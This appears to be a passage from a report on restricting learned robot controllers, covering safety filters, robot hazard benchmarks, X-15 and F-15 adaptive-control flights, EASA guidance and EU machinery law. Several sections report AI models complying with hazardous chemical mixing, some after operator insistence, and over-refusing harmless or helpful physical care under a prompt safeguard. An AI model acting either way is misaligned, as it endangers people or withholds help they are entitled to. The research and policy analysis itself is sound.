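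On one set of ten simulated tasks, the filter raised the share of π0.5's attempts without a violation from 70.5% to 94.0%. Task success fell from 88% to 83%, but the share of attempts that were both safe and successful rose from 62.0% to 81.5%. Across three robot models and several versions of these tasks, the filter raised safety by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points.

Learned world models did far worse. The best learned critic rated a dangerous moment as riskier than a safe one 86% of the time, but a critic that wasn't given the proposed movement did equally well, so the score mostly reflected how dangerous the situation already was. When critics that were given the movements compared a safe and an unsafe one at the same moment, they ranked the pair correctly only 55–56% of the time, where chance is 50%. A company could therefore truthfully advertise the 86% score for a filter that can barely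 distinguish safe movements from unsafe ones.

Even with a perfect simulator, typical errors of about 3 mm in the positions of objects removed 70% of the safety gain on one set of tasks and 34% on another. The calculation also took 5 to 8 seconds on Bolla's computer when the first movement looked unsafe, but the robot needs a new decision every quarter of a second.

A simpler version of the filter, which ignored the policy's alternatives and considered only lifting the arm, kept most of the benefit. Its safety rate was within 4 points of the full version's on both sets of tasks tested. So the filter can respond to danger with a crude movement, as long as it can accurately compare that movement with the proposed one.

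### Simple checks on complicated plans

When a model plans an entire dinner, a filter small enough for engineers to understand cannot interpret the plan it is meant to check. It may therefore allow a step that looks harmless but leads to a bad result.

The usual defence of action limits is that the system enforcing them does not need to follow the robot's plan. An overload sensor in a lift works without information about where the passengers are going. Likewise, a filter that keeps an arm 10 cm from people's faces works the same way whether the robot is reaching for a spoon, a knife or nothing. This is a good defence for limits on speed, force and distance, which is also why machinery rules can set such limits. It requires a property that sensors can measure and that indicates harm.

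Limits on speed, force and distance don't stop a robot from pouring ammonia into bleach, because the motion can satisfy all three. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six vision-language models on eleven laboratory and household tasks with hazards of this sort. The instructions are harmless in themselves, unlike an explicit instruction in *ForesightSafety Bench* to mix bleach with ammonia, and the danger comes from what is in the scene. In one task, the model has to make a buffer solution from two bottles that turn out to contain bleach and hydrochloric acid. In another, it has to move a knife off a cutting board, and the only free space is a child's toy box.

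The models chose the dangerous action in 14% of cases when they answered questions about an imagined robot, and in 47% when they controlled a simulated arm through commands such as "pick" and "pour". The 47% includes cases where they complied after an operator insisted. The arm already had a motion planner that could avoid collisions, but avoiding collisions does not stop the arm from putting something dangerous in the toy box.

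The difference came from the three models with downloadable weights, such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which went from 2% to 80%. Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31% across the test formats, and two GPT models stayed at or below 10%. Better models therefore help a great deal, although Alt also found signs that the safest ones were too cautious when there was no hazard.

In 55% of the unsafe episodes where a model controlled a robot step by step, the model's output had identified the hazard before the robot went ahead. A checker that paused the robot whenever this output mentioned a danger might have prevented about half of these episodes, but the number of false alarms it would have raised is unknown.

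A simple rule can also catch dangerous mixtures if somebody supplies the facts about what is being mixed. *SayDo*'s simulator attaches a label to each substance and moves the label when the robot pours, so a few lines of code can detect bleach and acid in the same beaker. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* similarly tracks the effects of each step to check plans before the robot moves. In its example, a robot plans to heat soup in a metal pot. The plan breaks a rule only when the robot turns on the microwave with the pot inside. The checker reports the violation and its cause, and the planner revises the plan to use a glass bowl. Tracking earlier steps in this way would also catch two pours that are harmless alone but dangerous together.

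On 210 simulated kitchen tasks, this checker cut the share of plans with a hazardous action from 11.9% to zero, while the planner's success rate rose from 56.8% to 77.3%. When the checker rejected plans without explaining why, the success rate fell to 63.4% and the share of safe tasks wrongly refused rose from 20.2% to 33%. Simply listing the rules in the planner's prompt reduced hazardous plans to 0.9%, so most of the safety gain seems to come from having written the rules down.

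But people had verified the description of each scene by hand. The system's own method of describing a scene from images was 76.3% accurate and took nearly three minutes. If the system records a bottle as water when it has been refilled with something else, the checker will reason correctly from that record and approve the pour. The checker also misses any hazard for which nobody wrote a rule.

Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) reports a similar view from researchers at Penn and two other universities. One of them, Hamed Hassani, says, "Safety can't rest on a single guardrail at the end." The researchers recommend explicit rules for the model, checks at several stages, and training data that shows when an action is safe or unsafe.

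### Refusing to help

Restrictions can also stop a robot from helping people, particularly when the task requires pushing on a human body. Xie, Rice and Correll (2025), in *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, asked three vision-language models to plan forces for three helpful tasks (setting a dislocated wrist, making a surgical incision and massaging a neck) and three harmful ones (breaking a wrist, stabbing a man and strangling someone). They then added a safeguard to the prompt, based on Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being, and told the models to stop if they might break that law.

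The safeguard cut the share of harmful requests that produced a forceful plan from 53% to 19%, and the share of helpful requests that did so from 50% to 39%. In a second test, where the models set the strength of a robot's grip, harmful grasps fell from 67% to 1.7% and helpful ones from 91% to 45%. The safeguard also prevented some very gentle help, such as feeling a swollen wrist for a fracture.

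Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. In the grip test, GPT 4.1 Mini kept all of its helpful responses when the safeguard was added. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already refused every harmful grasp without the safeguard, so adding it only reduced the model's helpful responses, from 73% to none.

No robot touched anyone in this study. The researchers counted a force plan as helpful if the force was above a threshold, and a grip plan as helpful if the grip was above zero, but did not test whether either would help the patient. The models are now old, and the safeguard was one deliberately simple paragraph. The percentages therefore provide little evidence of how much a careful restriction would reduce helpfulness today, and no direct evidence about limits on training data. More generally, a cap on force low enough to prevent a robot from breaking a wrist might also prevent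 it from setting a broken one.

Xie and colleagues argue that robots must sometimes exceed their safety thresholds to learn skilled physical care, such as helping elderly people at night, but they reject the idea that developers should remove safeguards. A strict filter would prevent robots from exceeding those thresholds. Letting the robot practise on a dummy first, with a looser filter, would avoid much of the conflict, but the robot would get no feedback about pain.

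## Flight records of adaptive and learned controllers

Most of the evidence on limits so far comes from simulations and laboratory robots, but aviation has a longer record. NASA flew piloted aircraft with self-adjusting controllers in the 1960s and again in the 2000s. European regulators are now writing rules for machine learning in aircraft.

### The loss of an X-15

NASA and the US Air Force flew the X-15, a rocket plane, 199 times between 1959 and 1968, at up to Mach 6.7 and 350,000 feet. On a high flight it went from thick air to almost none and back within minutes, so the same movement of a control surface could turn the plane sharply and then, a little later, hardly at all.

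A simplified calculation shows why this makes control difficult. Let $e$ be the gap between the rotation the pilot wants and the rotation the plane has. The controller corrects it with a strength $K$, called the gain, and $b$ measures how strongly the control surfaces act in the surrounding air. After each correction, the gap becomes

$$e_{\text{next}} = (1 - bK)\,e$$

In thin air with $b = 0.1$, a gain of 5 halves the gap at each step. In thick air with $b = 0.5$, the same gain multiplies the gap by −1.5, so the plane overshoots by more each time. A gain of 1 would halve the gap at each step in thick air, but would remove only a tenth of it in thin air.

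Two of the three X-15s had a simpler system that moved the control surfaces to oppose any rotation. The third had Honeywell's MH-96, which changed its own gains in flight so that the plane would respond like a reference model, a description of how an aircraft should move. Engineers wrote the rule it used to adjust its gains instead of training it on data, so it was not a learned controller.

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams died flying the third X-15. A minute after a B-52 released the plane, arcing in the motor of an onboard experiment began to disturb the plane's electrical system. Adams reported warning lights for a computer and his instruments, and changed the mode of his attitude display. The plane's heading then drifted without his noticing. Investigators blamed vertigo and a heavy workload, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*. The plane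 went out of control at 230,000 feet and near Mach 5, according to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*. When it fell into thicker air, the adaptive system made it oscillate in pitch until aerodynamic forces broke it apart, according to The Aviationist's *That Time an X-15 Rocket Plane Entered Hypersonic Spin at Mach 5* (2017).

NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* lists the adaptive system as a contributor to the crash but gives the electrical fault as the initiating event. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the plane's abnormal behaviour with a detailed computer model of the MH-96, which is good evidence that the controller contributed.

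The accident statistics add very little evidence about the adaptive system's safety. The crash came on the third plane's 65th flight, so even if the adaptive system had made no difference, the programme's only fatal accident had about a one in three chance (65/199) of happening to that plane. The third plane was also the only X-15 with advanced pilot displays, which makes it harder to compare with the other two. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the first and only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control, but few crewed vehicles have had such systems, so the absence of other fatal accidents is weak evidence that they are safe.

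Most of the limits proposed for robot learning would not have helped Adams. A limit on data use would not have applied, and the MH-96 would easily have met a cap on model complexity because it adjusted only a few numbers. Freezing the gains might have prevented the final oscillation, but only if the frozen values suited dense air, and it would not have prevented the earlier loss of control.

A maximum gain that fell as the air grew denser might have been a better limit. But it would have required a reliable measurement of air density, and an electrical fault had already disturbed the instruments on that flight.

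Engineers kept working on adaptive control. Dydek and colleagues used later theory to design an adaptive controller for the X-15 that they could prove correct. NASA's design for the Space Launch System, its large Moon rocket, includes an adaptive system that borrows from the X-15.

### An F-15 that learned in flight

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System used learning and was meant to keep a damaged aircraft flyable. NASA tested it on a heavily modified F-15 fighter with canards, which are extra control surfaces near the nose.

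If a network is trained on the ground to represent an aircraft's aerodynamics and then frozen, it will still represent an intact aircraft after a control surface jams. An online network can keep learning from how the aircraft actually moves. NASA's fact sheet on the project describes two generations of online networks. The first was meant to map the aerodynamic changes that a failure caused and pass that information to the flight controls. A later version responded directly to errors in the aircraft's motion, without identifying their cause.

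The online network worked inside a conventional controller. In simplified form, engineers describe an aircraft's motion as

$$\dot{x} = Ax + Bu$$

where $x$ is its state, $u$ is the position of its control surfaces, $A$ describes how it moves by itself and $B$ describes how it responds to its controls. If $A$ and $B$ are known, the controller can solve for the $u$ that produces the motion the pilot wants:

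$$u = B^{-1}(\dot{x}_{\text{wanted}} - Ax - w)$$

The network supplies the correction $w$, which should stay near zero on an intact aircraft. After damage, the real $A$ or $B$ no longer matches the stored one, so the aircraft deviates from its reference model, and the network adjusts its parameters to reduce the deviation.

*Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* describes flights in 2006 in which the network learned in real time while software imitated failures. Pilots flew two kinds of failure:

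- a change to $A$, in which software altered the canards' response to the angle of the oncoming air, which the aircraft needed for stability
- a change to $B$, in which software froze one of the horizontal tail surfaces (stabilators), so that a command to pitch could also make the aircraft roll

In these tests, NASA kept the aircraft subsonic and within a restricted range of flight conditions. It simulated failures without disabling any real control surface, and tried each one in a piloted simulator first. Safety disengagements could switch off the adaptive system. Pilots flew in formation and tracked another aircraft, with and without adaptation, and rated the handling on a standard scale. The project aimed for an improvement of one handling level under a simulated failure.

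For the first failure, Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports that adaptation improved the destabilised aircraft's stability margins. The test was easier than planned because the real F-15 was more stable than its aerodynamic model had predicted, and the team had to rewrite the software to destabilise it further. In a separate summary, Bosworth adds that the network's parameters moved in the right direction, that turbulence and sensor noise did not harm the learning, and that only very aggressive pilot inputs triggered the safety disengagements.

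Results were worse with the frozen stabilator. In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes tested whether the network could separate pitch from roll again. Overall, adaptation gave little or no improvement, and it made the aircraft prone to pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's corrections arrive too late or too strongly and keep the aircraft swinging. Bosworth attributes this to an interaction between the pilot, who was getting used to the damaged aircraft, and the network, which was changing how the aircraft responded at the same time.

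A pilot can learn to fly an aircraft that handles badly if it always does so in the same way. This is a good argument for freezing a controller while somebody is using it, and it probably applies to a person guiding a robot's arm by hand. But NASA later redesigned the network to reduce the oscillations and reported significantly better performance in flight, so the problem came at least partly from the original design, not from online learning itself.

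These flights compared a learning controller with one that did not adapt at all, which is a weak baseline. They do not show how the online network would have performed against a frozen network whose training had included jammed stabilators.

### Europe's rules for learned functions

Both NASA programmes flew research aircraft. Anyone who wants to sell a learned function for ordinary aircraft in Europe has to satisfy the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which has published guidance on machine learning but has not finished its binding rules.

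The fullest published version is the second issue of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024. It covers only models frozen at the time of approval and excludes reinforcement learning. It sorts systems by how much authority they have. At Level 1, the system assists a person who makes the decisions and carries them out. At Level 2, the system can act by itself, but a person oversees it and can override it. Level 3 systems have full authority, and the paper does not cover them.

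A second limit depends on what a failure could cause. Aviation engineers give each piece of software or hardware an assurance level, from A for items whose failure could be catastrophic down to E for those with no effect on safety. EASA will at first accept supervised learning, where the training examples come with correct answers, only at level C or below. It will accept learning without such answers only at level D. The limit applies even to tiny networks that verification tools can check completely, such as those of ACAS Xu.

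Ordinary aviation software has to meet written requirements, which engineers break down into smaller ones and test the software against. They cannot break down a requirement like "recognise a runway" in the same way, so EASA adds a process called learning assurance. It is meant to show, with suitable confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model works on new inputs and withstands disturbances.

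The developer first defines the operational design domain, a detailed statement of the conditions in which the learned component has to work. For a camera system that finds runways, this might include the weather, the light, the types of runway and the angle of approach. The developer then has to show that the data represents all of these conditions. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article that quotes EASA at length, lists further requirements, including traceable data, quality controls and independence between the training and test data sets. If a developer trained a system on every second picture from a landing and tested it on the others, the test would show little about how the system would perform at a new airport.

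These rules forbid hardly any data. They mostly push developers to collect more, including pictures of bad weather and unusual runways, which is closer to what Sinha and colleagues want for robots than to a rule restricting the range of data. They do limit the capability, because the developer has to declare in advance what the function is for and where it will work.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that manufacturers should use pilots' operational data only within the scope of the system originally certified, and only with the pilots' collective consent. This restriction on data use is meant to prevent commercial exploitation and punishment rather than accidents, but it would also stop a manufacturer from pooling the data to train a more general model.

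EASA's formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, followed in November 2025. Halldale quotes the agency as saying that continuous or online learning is not allowed in certified environments "at this stage". Developers can still retrain a model on the ground and release a new version through a controlled, documented change, while operators monitor the system for declining performance. This lets a fleet improve from experience while every aircraft flies with a tested version.

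That rule might well not have covered the MH-96, because EASA wrote it for systems that learn from data, and engineers wrote the MH-96's adjustment method by hand. A ban on online learning in robots would have the same gap unless it covered every controller that changes its own gains. But a ban that broad would also prohibit many useful, well-understood controllers.

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the proposal was still awaiting EASA's responses to public comments. A second proposal will apply it to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems, and took comments on it until August. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft, it covers only AI built for specific jobs, because general AI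 "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified". The post also describes a new allowance that could lower the assurance requirement by one level for a system that clearly makes flying safer overall, but never where a failure could be catastrophic.

There appears to be no public record of an approved learned function that controls an aircraft. The company Daedalean applied in December 2021 for approval of a network that spots other aircraft through a camera. It planned to have the network certified at level C in 2023, but there is no public sign that this happened. Daedalean's roadmap also included an emergency landing system at level B, in which a network would control the aircraft directly. EASA's 2024 guidance rules that out for now.

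Most of the uses that EASA is studying involve perception or planning rather than flight control. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists spotting traffic, finding runways, inspecting aircraft for damage and managing the flow of air traffic, among others. Robot makers are unlikely to wait as long for approvals as aircraft makers may have to. Andrew Mitchell, who runs training at the flight school FTE Jerez, tells Halldale that EASA expects no Level 2 approvals before 2035, and none before 2050 for systems that people cannot override.

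### From aircraft to household robots

The flight record supports freezing a controller during use and limiting its authority according to the harm it could do, but only weakly, because there are so few flights. The third X-15 had one fatal accident in 65 flights, so the 95% confidence interval for its true rate of fatal accidents runs from about one in 2,600 flights to one in 12. Twenty household robots each doing ten tasks a day would complete as many tasks in one day as the X-15 programme had flights.

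The people in these flights also had more training and support than home users would. Adams was a test pilot with a ground crew watching his flight data, and the accident board still concluded that the control room needed a display of the plane's heading. The F-15's pilots knew that they were testing an adaptive controller and could report an oscillation in precise terms. A person at home would get no such briefing and might think the robot was just behaving oddly. Very aggressive inputs switched off the F-15's learning system, and children would often give a home robot such inputs.

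Aircraft controllers also have a much better-defined job than household robots. The F-15's network always had a number to reduce, the difference between the aircraft's motion and the reference model's. There is no such reference model for keeping a kitchen, so a robot that learned online from its owner's corrections could follow them perfectly and still learn something unsafe, such as storing the bleach next to the juice.

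Household robots have less need than aircraft to learn online in order to survive damage. An aircraft with a jammed stabilator has to keep flying, which is the main reason to let its controller learn in the air. A robot with a jammed elbow can usually put down what it is holding, stop and wait for a repair. Freezing the robot's controller would mostly sacrifice conveniences such as learning where a family keeps its plates, and a developer could store that information in a memory with limited effects while leaving the controller's parameters unchanged.

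EASA's demand for a declared domain would be harder to transfer to robots. For a robot that wipes tables with water, a developer could list the surfaces, lighting and obstacles, and collect data to match. For a robot told to "clean the kitchen", the list would have to include everything people keep in their kitchens, including under the sink.

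## Machinery law and robot safety standards

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It will require Europe's robot makers to declare a domain for some robots. It does not limit model size or ban any training data, but it does restrict what certain machines may do and how they may change after sale.

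### Duties on the control system

Annex III of the Regulation contains its mandatory safety requirements. Most concern ordinary machine hazards, such as sharp edges and falling parts. But section 1.2.1 adds three duties for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with some autonomy:

- The control system must not make the machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space".
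- Software-based safety systems must allow the recording of data on their safety-related decisions, and those records must last a year.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine, so that it stays safe.

The limit on movement space is the easiest to inspect, because an inspector can mark a boundary on the floor and try to get the robot to cross it. The limit on tasks is much harder to check.

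Under the recording duty, a manufacturer has to show the records only to a national authority that gives reasons for asking, and only to demonstrate that the machine meets the law. A separate log must show which versions of the safety software the machine has received, for five years after each upload. With both logs, an authority could find out which version of a safety filter let a robot pour ammonia into bleach, but not which recordings the model had learned from.

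Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, takes correction to mean that people can interrupt or correct the robot's actions. A stop button would meet much of that duty. If the duty also includes repairing the model, it is harder to meet, because edited robot models have refused a task when given it from the start but finished it when they took over halfway.

The Regulation also forbids any change to the settings or rules of a control system, whether or not the system evolves, that could lead to a hazardous situation. This applies to changes made by the machine or its operators, even during a learning phase. It is the Regulation's clearest limit on online learning. It allows any learning that stays harmless, so it is looser than the rule for European aircraft, which excludes online learning for now. But it is broader in that it would apply to a hand-written controller that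 adjusts its own gains.

A robot could therefore learn where a family keeps its plates but not learn to move faster near children. In a vision-language-action (VLA) model, changing the parameters to teach one skill can affect others, so a manufacturer would struggle to show that learning about plates leaves the robot's other behaviour unchanged. The practical ways to comply are to freeze the model or to pass its outputs through a safety filter that learning cannot alter.

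The Regulation also covers part of the hijacking threat that worries RAND, because its rules make it harder to replace a controller. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. Manufacturers must identify and protect the software that safety depends on, and the machine must collect evidence of any change to its installed software.

### Who checks

For most machines, the manufacturer assesses the product, declares that it meets the requirements and attaches the CE mark. Part A of Annex I lists six categories that need an independent assessor, called a notified body. Four cover conventional equipment such as vehicle lifts. The other two are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions, and similar systems built into a machine.

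Under the Regulation, a safety function carries out a protective measure against a risk, and the risk could increase if the function fails. This includes emergency braking but not folding towels. For a built-in system, the notified body assesses only that system, not the whole robot. If a company sells a learned safety filter separately and has it assessed, robot makers can build it in without having it assessed again. This could create a market for certified filters, which would suit small firms that can't afford to certify their own.

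### The dispute over frozen models

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear whether the term covers frozen models, which make up most of the learned models in machines. The answer determines who must obey the three special duties and who needs a notified body.

Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that the European Union's requirement for outside assessment does cover frozen networks, which have stopped learning. On this reading, the requirement depends on whether a model's behaviour was learned, not on when. A frozen network can respond to patterns that nobody programmed, and its mistakes are as hard to predict as those of a network that is still learning. Intertek sells assessments of AI systems, so it would gain from this reading, but the law's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the rules, offer some support. One recital justifies outside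 assessment by the systems' "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity". Frozen networks also depend on data and are just as opaque as networks that are still learning.

The case for the narrow reading starts with the next recital, which exempts software from the third-party rules if it is "incapable of learning or evolving" and its programming covers only certain automated functions. A frozen model meets the first condition because it can't learn after release, but it arguably fails the second because nobody programmed it in the usual sense.

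Other parts of the text favour the narrow reading more clearly. Manufacturers must assess hazards that might arise during the machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour, which suggests evolution after sale. If every learned model counted, the legislators could have written "using machine learning" and left out "self-evolving". The narrow reading seems to fit the wording somewhat better, although the broad one seems to address the risks better.

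Official guidance has not settled the matter. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page that tracks the Commission's forthcoming guide, the Commission's expert group endorsed chapters on cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines on 5 November 2026. The draft on AI safety functions still lacked full approval from its editorial group. The guide will not be binding, so a court may have to decide.

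### Both readings in the kitchen

A household robot might fall entirely outside the Machinery Regulation, which excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the EU's directives on low-voltage or radio equipment. The recitals give the example of a washing machine with Wi-Fi, and a kitchen robot will almost certainly have Wi-Fi too. It is unclear whether a humanoid that cooks, cleans and carries the shopping is a "household appliance". If it is, the Regulation would cover the same robot in a restaurant but not in a home, where young children are more likely to be present.

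Suppose a restaurant robot has a frozen vision-language-action model (VLA) that plans and pours, a learned filter that checks for people and dangerous chemicals, and a hand-written speed limit. The VLA and the filter were both trained on data, but of the two, only the filter is meant to protect people.

| Part of the robot | If only continued learning counts | If frozen models count too |
|---|---|---|
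| Frozen VLA | General safety requirements | Also the limits on task and space, and the duty of correction |
| Frozen learned filter | General requirements, assessed by the manufacturer | Special duties and a notified body |
| Filter that keeps learning | Special duties and a notified body | The same |
| Hand-written speed limit | General requirements | General requirements |

The VLA that does the pouring performs no safety function, so under either reading it would not need assessment by a notified body, though the filter that might stop the pour could. This gives manufacturers a reason to prefer a hand-written filter, or to use as little learned protection as they can justify. They must still eliminate or reduce every hazard in their risk assessment, but a hand-written filter would be poor at telling bleach from water.

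The position changes if the manufacturer relies on the VLA to refuse dangerous mixtures. That refusal would be a protective measure, and the VLA would arguably ensure a safety function. On the broad reading, a notified body would have to assess a model with billions of parameters, which nobody knows how to do thoroughly. Although the law doesn't mention model complexity, it thus gives developers a reason to keep safety functions separate from the main model.

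The dispute matters less for a filter sold separately. Devices that detect people are also listed in Part B of Annex I. Their manufacturers must use a notified body unless they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). A harmonised standard is one that the EU has officially accepted as a way to meet a law. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on workplace risks, notes that no harmonised standards on AI exist yet under the Regulation. A separately sold, learned person detector may therefore need a notified body for now, even if "self-evolving" excludes frozen models.

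### What is a "defined task"?

In their recitals, the legislators describe machinery that works on defined tasks in structured environments and can learn new actions within them. This description fits a welding robot that learns a better path along a seam much better than it fits a VLA, because a VLA's users define the task each time they give it an instruction.

Mahler raises this problem for robots in general. Users often decide what a robot does and where, and they change their minds. New software or a new hand can also expand what the robot is meant to do. He expects future standards to specify how the limits should adapt.

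The strictest solution would be a list of permitted tasks, such as wiping surfaces, loading the dishwasher and pouring liquids. An inspector could give the robot other instructions and check that it refuses. This would be a real capability restriction, enforced when an instruction arrives, regardless of what else the model could do. But the list would still allow the robot to pour bleach into a sink and then add ammonia, which would produce toxic gas.

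A manufacturer would rather define the task as "household chores requested by the user". That definition would cover almost anything a customer wants, but it would also cover hazardous actions such as mixing two cleaning products.

Alternatively, the latest instruction could define the task. A robot that washes the car when asked to clean the sink would break the rule, but one that cleans the sink with both chemicals would not, because it is doing what it was asked. This definition would help against robots that ignore instructions, but not against robots that follow bad ones.

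A much older kind of rule covers the accident better. Section 1.1.3 of the same annex requires that products "used or created" during a machine's use, which would include chloramine gas, do not endanger people. The rule applies to any machine, whatever its controller has learned, and the manufacturer must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. It seems foreseeable that someone would ask a robot to use every cleaner under the sink. The rule requires the right outcome but doesn't explain how the manufacturer can achieve it.

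The legal definition of machinery has a similar difficulty. It requires parts joined together "for a specific application", which the recitals describe as well-defined operations. Mahler takes the sensible view that robots generally count as machinery unless one of the exclusions applies. A lawyer might argue instead that a robot with no specific application is not finished machinery, and that whoever gives it one must complete the assessment. Taken literally, this would make a restaurant owner who asks a humanoid to wash dishes responsible for certifying it.

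### The AI Act after July 2026

The EU's AI Act originally applied to high-risk AI in machinery alongside the Machinery Regulation. Mahler found that the two laws duplicated each other. For example, both required human oversight and record-keeping, though one required records to be kept for a year and the other for at least six months.

In July 2026 the European Union amended both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The AI Act's detailed requirements no longer apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the German occupational safety body KAN, notes that this change came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

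The new requirements will bring the first substantial rules on robot training data. They must reflect the AI Act's provisions on data quality, which require data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Like EASA's guidance, this pushes developers to collect more data. For example, a developer who trains a filter to recognise people could break the rule by leaving out recordings of children, wheelchair users or people lying on the floor. The Commission must also carry over the Act's requirements on risk management, human oversight, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

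An AI system in a machine is high-risk only if it is either a safety component or the product itself, and only if the law requires a third-party assessment. The amendments define a safety component quite broadly. They exclude AI used solely for convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger people. A VLA that moves a heavy arm could easily qualify. The requirement for a third-party assessment still depends on the term "self-evolving", so the dispute over frozen models may also determine whether the 2028 requirements apply to them.

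A home robot excluded from the Machinery Regulation might also escape the AI Act's high-risk rules. The AI Act still applies directly to radio equipment, but under the amendments a third-party check required only because of radio interference does not make a product high-risk. General consumer safety law would still apply to the robot.

The AI Act contains one number related to model size. It presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act allows such models but gives their providers extra duties, such as testing and incident reporting. A model the size of π0.7 would need about 330 trillion tokens of training data to reach the threshold. It is also unclear whether a model that mostly outputs robot movements is "general-purpose" in the Act's sense.

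### What the standards limit

Laws like the Machinery Regulation set goals and leave the engineering detail to standards. Manufacturers don't have to follow a standard, but if they follow a harmonised one, the law presumes that their product meets the requirements that standard covers. None of the main robot or functional-safety standards caps a model's parameter count or bans a source of training data.

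| Document | Subject | Bearing on learned controllers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots | Evidence that safety functions such as stopping and speed limits are reliable |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care and service robots | Evidence on risks, sensors and safe operation |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that balance | Still a draft in 2025, so no settled requirements |
| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems of all kinds | Required development process and failure limits; advises against some uses of AI |
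| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in functional safety | Advice only |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Successor to TR 5469 | Meant to turn the advice into requirements |

Papers cite different editions of ISO 13482, which causes some confusion. Perlo and colleagues cite a 2025 edition, while *ARC-2* (2026), a November paper on keeping AI systems compliant as they change, still cites the 2014 one. Perlo and colleagues describe the 2025 edition as emphasizing reliable sensors, handling uncertainty and using several types of sensor to verify a decision. For the kitchen robot, adding a gas sensor to the camera would help with the refilled bottle of bleach.

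The usual safe response to danger is to stop a machine and cut its power, but a two-legged robot without power falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. ISO 25785-1 has to deal with this problem. The Machinery Regulation allows an operational stop that keeps the motors powered, as long as the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition, and an emergency stop may trigger protective movements. A humanoid could therefore crouch before it shuts down. If a learned controller does the crouching, it is performing a safety function and has to be assessed as one.

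IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety-related electronics. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) describes it as a process model with required activities and documents. Engineers identify dangerous situations, assess the risk, and use stricter methods where the danger is greater. For random faults, such as a failed chip, they must also show that the probability of failure is below a limit. At the second of the standard's four safety levels, a function in continuous use must have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

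Confirming that rate by testing alone would take about 3 million hours without a failure, or 340 years for one robot. Engineers avoid this by adding up the known failure rates of the parts. That doesn't work for a network that mistakes ammonia for water, because no part has failed. Every copy of the network would also make the same mistake in the same situation. The standard treats such errors as systematic and relies on careful development to prevent them, which is hard to apply to behaviour that is learned rather than programmed.

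The 2010 edition also contains the closest thing in these documents to a restriction on learning. At the top three safety levels, it lists AI for correcting faults as "not recommended", along with software that reconfigures itself while running. Engineers can still use either, but they have to justify the choice. The advice covers only safety functions, so a developer could put a VLA of any size in front of a conventional filter and still follow it.

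TR 5469, published in 2024, sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess the first with existing safety standards. The second requires additional methods, which are available. No known set of methods is enough for the third. A small network whose outputs a tool can verify might fit the second class, while a VLA that must judge which liquids are safe to mix would probably fall into the third. Because large models are harder to assess, the classification acts somewhat like a limit on complexity, but a large model with good evidence could in principle do better than a small one without it.

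All of this assumes that assessing a robot once is enough. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey, finds that robot safety standards suit machines whose behaviour is fixed before release, and give no clear way to recertify a robot that keeps changing. It proposes approving each update instead of each action. It also finds that changes are easier to audit when they are stored outside the model's main parameters, for instance in an add-on adapter, because an inspector can at least see which file is new.

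### Approving changes in advance

US medical device regulation already has a system for approving updates in advance. Since a 2022 change in the law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one.

Under the FDA's 2024 guidance on AI devices, a manufacturer that plans to update its model should describe the planned changes, explain how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each version, and assess the benefits and risks. If an update fails its tests, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. A change outside the plan may need a new application. The guidance doesn't limit the number of parameters, so the new model could be ten times the size of the old one if the plan allowed it.

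A robot maker could write such a plan for grasping. The maker might add recordings of new cups and retrain the model every three months, but release a new version only if that version dropped no more cups than the last one, stayed below the same force limit near people and refused the same set of dangerous requests. The maker would have to test each version on fresh trials or allow for repeated testing on the same ones. If it tried 20 versions on one set of trials and released the best, it would need 83 trials, instead of the 42 needed for a single version, to get a margin of 0.19.

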